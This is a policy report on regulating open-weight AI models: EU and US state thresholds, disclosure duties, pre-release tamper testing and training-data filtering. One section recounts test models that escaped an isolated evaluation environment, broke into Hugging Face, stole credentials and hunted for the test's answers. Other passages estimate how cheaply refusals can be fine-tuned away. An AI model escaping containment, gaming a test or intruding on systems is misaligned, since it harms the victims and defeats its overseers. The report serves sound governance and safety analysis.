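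The 10^25 threshold may now be too low. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the threshold dated from 2023, that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission hadn't committed to changing it despite pressure from experts and EU governments. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for the year. The Commission can adjust the threshold and add benchmarks by a delegated act, without reopening the whole law. Raising the threshold alone would relieve developers of ordinary models, but it would also exempt some efficiently trained open models from the safety duties. Adding a capability test at the same time would keep those models covered.

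### What the open-source exemption covers

Article 53(2) exempts providers of open-source models from keeping technical documentation for regulators and from giving documentation to companies that build on the model. Under Article 54(6), an open-source provider outside the EU also doesn't have to appoint a representative there, which leaves the regulator without a local contact. The provider still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data, because publishing weights reveals little about the data or how the provider handled copyright. None of these exemptions apply if the model has systemic risk.

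To qualify, the provider must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. According to the European Commission, a licence fails if it

- limits the model to research or non-commercial use,
- forbids redistribution,
- requires further permission once a product passes a certain number of users, or
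- requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

The licence may require people to credit the author and to share modified versions on the same terms. It may restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and doesn't single out particular groups. The provider may verify users' identities before a download, as long as it doesn't discriminate unfairly, for instance by country of origin. A company like Z.ai, which wrote its own licence for GLM-5.3, would have to check each clause against these conditions.

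The provider can't charge for the model either. The Commission counts several indirect charges as payment, including compulsory support contracts, advertising on the only site that offers the model, and most collection of personal data in return for access. Optional paid services are allowed, so a developer can sell access through its own API while giving the weights away, as Moonshot does. K3.1 Pro would have failed the test during the twelve days when it was available only from Moonshot.

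Many models that people call open source would also fail to qualify for the exemption, as would any open-weight model with a research-only licence. The consequences are modest because the exemption only removes paperwork. With or without it, a small open-weight model has no systemic-risk duties under the Act, and a model above the systemic-risk line has all of them.

### When a modifier becomes the provider

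When a developer uploads its model to a site like Hugging Face, the developer remains the provider, not the site. If the developer clearly excludes the EU market, a company that builds the model into a product for that market becomes the provider instead. When the developer itself fine-tunes its model, the Commission treats the result as the same model at a later stage.

The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies another provider's model takes on a provider's duties. The Commission says this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If the modifier doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the cutoff is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if not, which is a third of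 the relevant legal threshold in each case.

The new provider's duties cover only the modification, such as the data added, unless the model is a systemic-risk model. In that case, the new provider has to notify the Commission and take on the full safety duties.

The one-third test works badly for safeguards. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on 300 million tokens, or 300,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, takes

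6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 7 × 10^20 FLOP,

about 0.002% of the original training. The parameter count is the same in both calculations, so the test comes down to the ratio of tokens, and a modifier would need about 5.2 trillion of them to reach a third. Yet 300 million tokens may be enough to weaken the model's refusals. The few dozen examples with which AISI could undo tamper-resistant safeguards would take far less, and abliteration needs hardly any training.

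The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet its test, which it describes as forward-looking. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission also says it expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances. A high threshold makes sense because, without one, a company that adapted a model to its customer-service records could take on the duties of an AI developer.

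A regulator could apply the general test to someone who removes a model's refusals by arguing that this changes its systemic risk. The law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge notes that the Commission intends to judge significant changes case by case. But the person who removes refusals is often anonymous, so the extra duties might rarely be enforced. It makes more sense to expect the original developer to plan for cheap modifications. The Commission's reasoning supports this, since it holds large modifiers responsible because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how they will change the risk, whereas anyone who publishes weights can foresee that somebody will remove the refusals.

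### The American states' thresholds

California, New York and Illinois now use nearly identical definitions of frontier models and large frontier developers. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

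New York's RAISE Act uses the same two figures (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The governor signed an earlier version in December 2025 and the amended one on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The earlier version required a training cost above $100 million as well as 10^26 operations. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the final version adopted California's definition instead. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also uses 10^26 and $500 million. The state's governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

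| Law | Compute line | Revenue line | Open models | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP for presumed systemic risk | None | Exempt from some paperwork, unless they have systemic risk | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | $500 million for extra duties | Same rules as closed models | Enacted September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | $500 million for extra duties | Same rules as closed models | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
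| Illinois act | 10^26 | $500 million for extra duties | Same rules as closed models | Signed July 2026 |

OpenAI has said the three states are beginning to create "a de facto national framework", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

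None of the three definitions depends on whether the weights are public. They cover releasing a model because "deploying" one includes making it available for others to modify or copy. A company with less than $500 million in annual revenue is still a frontier developer with some basic publication and reporting duties, while larger ones must also publish a safety framework. In New York, though, the main civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a start-up that published a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have duties but wouldn't face those penalties for breaking them.

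These laws mostly don't cover people or companies that modify existing models. In California and New York, a developer counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, the required amount of computing, so fine-tuning someone else's model isn't enough. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) interprets New York's act as excluding companies that only use, host, license or build on others' models. New York also exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state.

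California's legislators recognised in the act that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risk in the future and require more legislation. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the act's definitions of the models and companies it covers. It has to favour definitions that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. These are good criteria, but both favour compute over measured capability. The department also can only recommend changes to the definitions.

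### How distillation gets around a compute line

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on answers produced by a strong model, the teacher. The student can acquire much of the teacher's ability, though perhaps not all of it, without repeating the teacher's training. Skill at long tasks, such as a multi-stage cyberattack, is probably harder to pass on than skill at giving short answers.

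Under the Commission's guidelines, if the synthetic data isn't public, the provider must count the computing used to generate it, including for answers it threw away. The provider doesn't have to count the computing used to train the teacher model.

Suppose a developer uses Llama 3.1 405B to write a trillion tokens. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this uses 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The developer then trains a 30-billion-parameter student model on 10 trillion tokens, including the synthetic ones, which takes another 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the EU threshold of 10^25. If the compute used to train Llama also counted, the total would be about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the threshold.

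Counting a teacher model's training compute towards its student's total would cause other problems. For example, a tiny model that had learned to summarise emails from a large one would be classed as a systemic-risk model. New York's original bill, as published by the State Senate, avoided this by covering a model distilled from a frontier model only if the student's own compute cost more than $5 million. The amended act omits that clause. The clause would have been hard to enforce against a developer that secretly used a competitor's hosted model as the teacher, but it did address the gap in coverage of distilled models.

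The EU has a partial remedy because its legal test is capability. A distilled model that matches the most advanced models counts as having systemic risk even if it falls below 10^25 FLOP. But for now only the compute thresholds trigger the duty to notify, so the Commission would have to find such a model itself. The state definitions have no capability test.

### Capability or openness

Many defenders of open models argue that a law should regulate models by what they can do, regardless of how developers release them. Their best recent evidence is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, in which the dangerous models were closed-weight.

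OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks based on real software flaws. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, uses accounts from OpenAI and Hugging Face to piece together what happened next. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI had reduced their refusals and switched off its usual filters to measure their full ability. The test environment was meant to be isolated, with network access only for installing software packages. The models found a way out, broke into Hugging Face and looked for the answers to the test.

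OpenAI's models got in through a malicious dataset that ran code on one of Hugging Face's machines. They then collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend, in many thousands of actions. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later.

A law that covered only open-weight models, or one that applied only after a model's public release, would have missed all of this. The EU's AI Act may reach further. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act can cover models that are never released publicly. The Commission's guidelines do treat a model as on the market if its developer uses it internally for work essential to a service for others, though it isn't obvious that a safety test would qualify.

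The defenders' experience also favours openness. Hosted models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack because their safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines, which also meant it didn't have to send the stolen credentials to an outside provider. Willison calls the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is hurting security. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, told reporters that safety needs "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

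The intrusion proves that closed models can be dangerous, but publishing a model's weights could still make such an attack harder to trace and stop. OpenAI was able to trace the attack to its own test, stop running the models and repair the environment. If a stranger had run a downloaded model with the same abilities, Hugging Face might still not know which model it was, and nobody could have withdrawn it.

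Stricter treatment of open weights can be justified because their release is irreversible. Suppose a regulator is unsure whether a model is dangerous. If it wrongly delays a safe model, the public loses some months of benefit. If it wrongly allows a dangerous hosted model, the developer can restrict the model once the mistake is clear, but a mistake about an open-weight model lasts for as long as the copies are useful to attackers. The regulator should therefore want more evidence before open weights are released than before a hosted model with the same abilities is.

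The argument has less force when the marginal risk is low. It supports using capability to decide which models a law covers, and openness to decide how much evidence the developer of a covered model needs before release. A rule based on openness alone would burden the developers of thousands of harmless models. A rule should still take openness into account, because a developer can correct a mistake in releasing a closed model but can't recall weights that others have downloaded.

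A rule that looks neutral can still affect open and closed models very differently. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced on 23 July, would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models on a government order, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Developers can't do that to copies of a model that others have downloaded. For open-weight models, the requirement would therefore either exclude downloaded copies or effectively ban developers from publishing the weights, and legislators should decide which they intend.

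## What developers must disclose

Disclosure rules require developers to give regulators, customers or the public certain information, but let them decide whether to release a model. Brookings explains that California took this approach instead of restricting what models can do. CSIS sees an emerging consensus that frontier developers should publish a safety framework, a document that sets out how they assess and reduce the most severe risks.

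The laws generally let a developer publish an open-weight model's safety report on the same day as its weights. Published weights can't be recalled, so finding a serious gap in the report after release mostly helps people prepare for the consequences.

### What the EU requires

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to prepare four documents, and Article 55 adds safety duties for systemic-risk models. The main recipient of these disclosures is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

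| Disclosure | Recipient | When | Owed by an exempt open-source model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | AI Office, national authorities | On request | No |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Those companies | Within 14 days of a request, under the Code of Practice | No |
| Copyright policy | AI Office, if it asks | In place by release | Yes |
| Training-data summary | The public | By release | Yes |
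| Safety framework and model report | AI Office | By release, under the Code of Practice | No, but systemic risk ends the exemption |
| Serious incident report | AI Office | Without undue delay | No, but systemic risk ends the exemption |

The technical documentation describes how the provider trained and tested the model and includes the evaluation results. It also covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, architecture, size and method of distribution, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

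Most providers of the most advanced models have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that they can use to demonstrate compliance. Its Model Documentation Form appeared in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and remained in the final Code, published that July. The form collects the required information, including the model's name and release date, architecture and size, licence, intended uses, the origin and selection of its training data, and the computing and energy used in training. Each entry is marked for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model, and those companies see less than regulators do.

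Two entries on the form would together help an investigator work out where an open-weight model found on a criminal's server came from. One identifies the authentic model, for example by a hash, a short code that is calculated from the weights and changes if anyone alters them. The other names any existing model that the provider modified to make this one. But the form isn't public, and a provider that qualifies for the open-source exemption doesn't have to fill it in.

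The copyright policy must cover how the provider respects copyright owners' decisions to opt out of having their work used for training. The training-data summary follows a Commission template and lists the main datasets and the websites from which the provider took the most text. Both documents mainly serve copyright owners. The provider of an exempt open-source model can therefore meet all its disclosure duties under Article 53 without publishing any safety results.

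Under the Code, the provider of a model with systemic risk sends the AI Office its safety framework and, by the time of release, a report on the model's risks and the measures against them. It publishes summaries only where these help to assess or reduce the risk. The Code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident: two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

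### What the American states require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Center Forward (2026). When a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large frontier developer must add a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also publish a safety framework, review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

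New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has very similar publication duties but a shorter deadline for incidents.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who work on safety, plus an anonymous internal channel at large developers | General state labour law |

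Illinois's law has nearly the same requirements and enforcement as the other two, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. It mainly adds a compulsory independent audit of large frontier developers, which campaigners had failed to get into the other laws. The audit matters because developers otherwise report on their own conduct. KPMG (2026) warns that a presidential executive order or the White House's national policy framework may override all three laws.

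California's SB 53 defines reportable incidents narrowly. Developers must report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model if someone dies or is injured as a result. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in only if the models had deceived it in this way. A regulator who wants to learn from near misses needs a broader definition.

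The penalties are also small. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million, the threshold for a "large" developer. The EU can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). California can also fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework. This is a strength of the law because it gives the framework legal force, but it also gives developers a reason to promise little.

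### Enforcement so far

The best-documented enforcement is in the EU. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their safety duties.

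Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked developers how they stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including some that hadn't published the training-data summary. Euractiv had earlier found that many developers' summaries were thin or missing.

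*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the recipients were in the US, Europe and Asia. The Commission didn't name them, so it isn't publicly known whether they included the leading Chinese open-weight developers. Some of the questions are less relevant to open-weight developers, which need to prevent theft of the weights only until release and have little usage to monitor afterwards. The questions about outside evaluators are much more relevant, because outside testing before release may be the last chance to find a problem in time.

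The EU AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had got into other organisations' systems. It found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Legal experts disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers these incidents. In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

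The public record therefore contains questions but no fines. This is partly deliberate. The AI Office prefers informal "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers when these aren't enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. If a company ignores a formal request, the Commission can send another and then fine it for not answering. Staffing is also a constraint. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

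The Future Society and other campaign groups have urged the EU to check what providers tell it, such as their training compute and test results, because the strictest duties depend on the providers' own declarations. Open-weight models are easier to regulate in this respect, since anyone with enough hardware can download the weights and repeat a published test without the developer's cooperation.

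### How open-weight developers perform

The broadest evidence comes from RAND, an American research organisation. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews how developers evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. The researchers argue that existing practices, mostly designed for closed models, miss risks specific to open weights, and they propose their own approaches. Only one family met all four criteria, labelled PE1 to PE4, and most met none.

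This is a poor result even if the criteria are demanding, because a developer could have met one or two of them without meeting all four. But the result is about how developers evaluate their models, and it doesn't show that the other 36 families are dangerous. The review covers open-weight families in general, so the result isn't specific to China.

Leading Chinese developers publish some safety results, but unevenly. DeepSeek included a safety assessment of R1 in its 2025 article in *Nature* and rated the model's own safety as moderate. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's exploit scores with and without its cuts to cyberattack material, a useful disclosure because it showed how little the cuts achieved. However, the most detailed public results on the hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and K3.1 Pro come from CAISI, AISI and private testers. Chinese policy may push developers towards more disclosure.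 *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the country's internet regulator published a new AI safety framework in September that extends to open-source models.

Even published test results can be hard to use. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a common format for reporting results and a tool that applies it to 5,816 models and 101,843 results. This revealed systematic gaps in what developers and others report. If a report omits the test settings, readers can't tell whether a model scored better because it is safer or because its test was easier.

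OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025 is an example of fuller disclosure. Before release, OpenAI fine-tuned the model as an attacker might, to remove its refusals and increase its dangerous abilities, and it published the results. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also lists which of the outside reviewers' recommendations OpenAI adopted and which it didn't. METR (2025), an AI evaluation nonprofit that reviewed the work, reports that OpenAI adopted five of the six most urgent recommendations and eight of 17 overall. METR's account was limited because OpenAI considers drafts confidential and asked it to remove a reference to one. METR reports that its conclusions didn't change.

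### An example of a useful disclosure

Suppose a developer is about to publish the weights of a model that is good at programming. It tests the model as released, then again after fine-tuning it to remove refusals and improve its hacking. It does the same with the most capable open-weight model already available.

| Test | As released | After adversarial modification | Best existing open model, modified the same way |
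|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered, out of 300 | 6 | 291 | 294 |
| Simulated networks broken into, out of 40 attempts | 8 | 14 | 5 |

A developer that published only the first column could advertise a 98% refusal rate. The second column shows that a modifier can almost eliminate the refusals, and the third shows that people can already get a model with hardly any. The refusal results therefore don't help much in estimating marginal risk. The hacking results matter more, because the modified model succeeded in 35% of its attempts, compared with 12.5% for the modified existing model. With 40 attempts each, that difference is unlikely to be chance. It gives a regulator a specific reason to ask for a delay, or at least to warn the people who defend networks.

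The developer would also have to publish the hash of the weights it tested, the number of attempts per task, and roughly how much data and money the modification took, so that others could interpret the table. Refusals that cost $50 to remove might be useful for honest users but would do little to stop attackers, while a cost of $500,000 would keep out many attackers, at least until somebody shared the modified version.

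The developer should list known failures in terms a business can act on. For example, the developer might report that the model followed instructions hidden in 9 of 200 test emails, or that it refuses dangerous requests less reliably in Swahili than in English. A business that wants the model to read its customers' emails would then know to limit what the model can do without a person's approval.

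The last part of the disclosure is advice for hosting companies. It should name the filters the developer recommends, the settings the developer used in its tests, and any compressed versions it didn't test. Hosts need this because the way they run a model affects how it behaves. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes tests in which gpt-oss-120b got noticeably different scores on the same mathematics problems depending on the host. Those tests measured ability, but a host's software could plausibly affect safeguards as well. The disclosure should also give an address where hosts can report misuse.

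### What disclosure cannot do

Nobody who downloads a model has to read the developer's report. A business may ignore the advice on filters because filters cost money, and a criminal may search the list of known failures for ones to exploit. The report also becomes less accurate as people modify the model. Someone who uploads a fine-tuned version may leave out the original safety results or copy them even though they no longer apply. Retesting every version isn't realistic, because there are so many and tampering tests take a lot of computing, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out. A regulator could at least require the developer to state that its results apply only to the weights it tested.

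Incident reporting is even weaker for open weights. The deadlines in California and New York start when the developer learns of an incident, and a developer rarely learns how its model is used on other people's machines. Even a company that hosts its own models can be slow to connect them to an attack, as OpenAI was with the Hugging Face break-in. A developer of open weights has no logs to search, so it could comply fully without reporting any incidents.

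Reports therefore also have to come from other people, mainly victims, investigators and hosting companies. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to accept incident reports from the public. The AI Office has opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on a model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). However, these channels are for suspected breaches of the law, and an attack with a downloaded model may not involve any breach by its developer. A central incident database would be more useful if it recorded the model's hash whenever investigators recovered the weights.

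Detailed results can also help attackers. A table of scores reveals fairly little, since anyone with the weights can run similar tests. The training examples that removed the refusals, the wording of successful jailbreaks and the records of successful break-ins would save an attacker real work. The developer also can't fix the weakness in copies that people already have. It makes sense to publish the scores and give the rest to a government tester in confidence. California allows developers to redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but they must describe the nature of what they removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. A developer could misuse redaction to hide embarrassing results, which is a good reason to let the regulator see the full version before the weights are public.

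## Testing a model before its weights are released

A developer that finds a dangerous ability before release can still retrain the model, publish a weaker one, limit who gets access, or keep the model on its own servers. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute therefore consider audits with full access to the weights one of the two most important techniques for managing open-weight models. The other is careful selection of the training data.

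*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a March 2026 review of 16 unsolved research problems, identifies OpenAI's gpt-oss as apparently the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it before release by fine-tuning it as an attacker would.

### The steps of a pre-release test

Testers begin by naming the threats, because whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon depends on that person's skills and resources. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A student working alone for a weekend calls for a different test from a state laboratory working for a year. Zhang wants developers to record these profiles before testing, much as medical researchers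 register the analysis plan for a trial, which would make it harder to choose a weaker attacker after seeing the results. The scheme comes from a master's project, so it is a proposal more than an established practice.

The tester then measures the model's capability with the filters and refusals off. Next, the tester estimates how capable a determined modifier could make the model, which is harder. To do this, the tester trains the model further in the dangerous field, gives it search and software tools, and lets it try many times, all within the budget in the threat profile.

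The tester then compares the modified model with models that people can already get. Ideally, those models receive the same extra training and tools. Otherwise, the new model will look more dangerous by comparison than it is.

The developer can now decide whether to release the weights, preferably using thresholds it set before seeing any test scores. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that these thresholds should be stricter for open-weight models. Z.ai wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, so at least one leading open-weight developer has endorsed stricter thresholds.

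Finally, the developer records the attackers it considered, the extra training it tried, the attempts that failed, the comparison models and the reasons for its decision. One format for this record is a safety case, which states a precise safety claim, the evidence for it and the argument connecting the two. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, consider safety cases particularly useful for decisions about open weights. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues for permitting powerful open models by default, but accepts that governments could require an outside evaluation and a documented release decision.

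### Why testing the released version isn't enough

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the version of gpt-oss meant for release scored zero on one set of questions about creating biological threats. It refused to answer, so the score did not measure its ability. After OpenAI trained the model not to refuse and gave it more practice in biology, it beat the approximate score of human experts.

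Developers need to test a model before releasing its weights even if they have built in defences against tampering. *TamperBench* (2026) reports tests of 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, in which defences added in the later stages of training mostly failed.

Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a model on ordinary, harmless data sometimes unintentionally weakens its refusals. A hospital that adapts a model to its own records would want to know how much weaker the refusals become, so a good test includes a few harmless modifications as well as hostile ones.

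However, no test can establish how dangerous a model could become in the worst case after modification. Researchers still don't know how to estimate this rigorously under realistic tampering, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. A tester who fails to make a model more dangerous may have used poor training data, and an attacker may find better data a year later. The test result is therefore a lower bound on how dangerous a modified model could be, and the developer should leave a margin above it.

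### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to what the company calls "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

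Wallace and colleagues assumed a skilled attacker who could collect specialist data and spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but who couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate close to 0% without harming its general abilities. Then they trained one version, with a web browser, to be as capable as possible in biology, and another to be as capable as possible in hacking.

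The biology training improved the model's performance considerably, partly because the model no longer refused requests. The modified model scored one point higher than OpenAI's hosted model o3 on one of four internal tests and lower on the other three. OpenAI had already rated o3 below High capability. The modified model did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit, it was about level with o3 and roughly three to five points ahead of DeepSeek's R1-0528 with browsing. The researchers concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability.

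After hacking training on 264 security puzzles, the model did slightly better on professional-level ones, but the difference was within the margin of error. In simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The researchers estimated by extrapolation that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the model did not reach High in either field.

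These conclusions were sensible for that model, but the hacking result is a poor guide to newer ones. Most of the failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools, which extra hacking practice didn't fix. Open models have since become much better at long tasks, and an unmodified Kimi K3.1 Pro can break into some simulated networks. Developers can't assume that specialised training would still add as little hacking ability as it did in 2025.

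The comparison was also uneven, because OpenAI modified its own model but not the rival open ones. This erred on the side of caution by overstating how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them. However, the test may have understated the model's absolute danger. The researchers acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools basic, and they didn't try putting back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

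### Safeguards that might survive tampering

With enough data and training, an attacker can undo any known safeguard in an open-weight model, so researchers try to make this expensive. Independent testers can usually defeat safeguards added after the main training within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, according to *Open Technical Problems*. (In each step, the computer adjusts the weights once after a small batch of examples.)

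The UK institute's finding that filtering the training data works much better comes from one set of experiments, reported in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. For some models, they removed text on biological topics that could help someone make a weapon. A keyword search flagged suspicious documents, and in one version a small language model then checked part of the flagged material and restored harmless documents. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests and much worse on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed.

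But filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them. They answered questions well when O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer. A second safeguard, which disrupts how the model processes dangerous topics, reduced this problem. None of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

The 10,000 steps look less impressive given how little time and money such an attack takes. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) calculates that one takes about ten hours on a single high-end chip and costs around $50, if the attacker already has suitable data. The team, which includes researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, also experimented with models that predict the structure and behaviour of proteins. Leaving viral proteins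 out of the training data reduced the models' ability with viruses but barely affected their other abilities. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored almost all of the lost performance, at a cost of between $47 and $79 for the largest size, 3 billion parameters.

A rough calculation suggests what the same attack might cost on a much larger model. Suppose that about 305 million tokens were also enough for a model that uses 35 billion parameters per token:

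6 × (3.5 × 10^10) × (3.05 × 10^8) ≈ 6.4 × 10^19 FLOP.

At the speed and price Maiwald and colleagues assume, that would take 50 to 60 hours on one chip and cost a little over $200. The real cost would be higher, because a model of that kind has to be split across many chips and larger models seem to need more retraining. But even a hundred times that cost would be about $20,000, far below the budget OpenAI assumed for its attacker.

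The cost of computing therefore won't stop a serious attacker. Difficulty finding the right data or a lack of skill in training models might, but only one person has to succeed, since that person can post the restored version for everyone else. Filtering is still worth doing because it blocks casual misuse and some attackers with little expertise, but it doesn't justify publishing a model that would be unacceptable without it.

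Filtering also has to be thorough. OpenAI cut the biology text in several of gpt-oss's training datasets by about half, and Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on the model's biological ability. *Open Technical Problems* suggests that removing an entire scientific field works better than removing a narrow topic. Losing a whole field would be a serious drawback for a general-purpose model, and removing all the knowledge relevant to hacking may not be possible.

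A newer approach makes the model worse at one subject while it learns everything else. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested this in *DETER*, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. They filtered out medical text, then regularly used some of it to push the model away from correct predictions. At about 1 billion parameters, an attacker would need 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to bring the model up to the level of an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage grew from about 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest, which is encouraging if the trend continues. But training a model of about 1 billion parameters on 2 million tokens takes less than a minute on one high-end chip.

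These results also show that a token count means little by itself. Filtering failed after 0.1 million tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, which measured how well the model predicted medical papers in general. It lasted for about 300 million in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, which measured answers to difficult questions about biological threats. A developer could therefore choose whichever test made its safeguard look stronger.

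### Removing a capability before release

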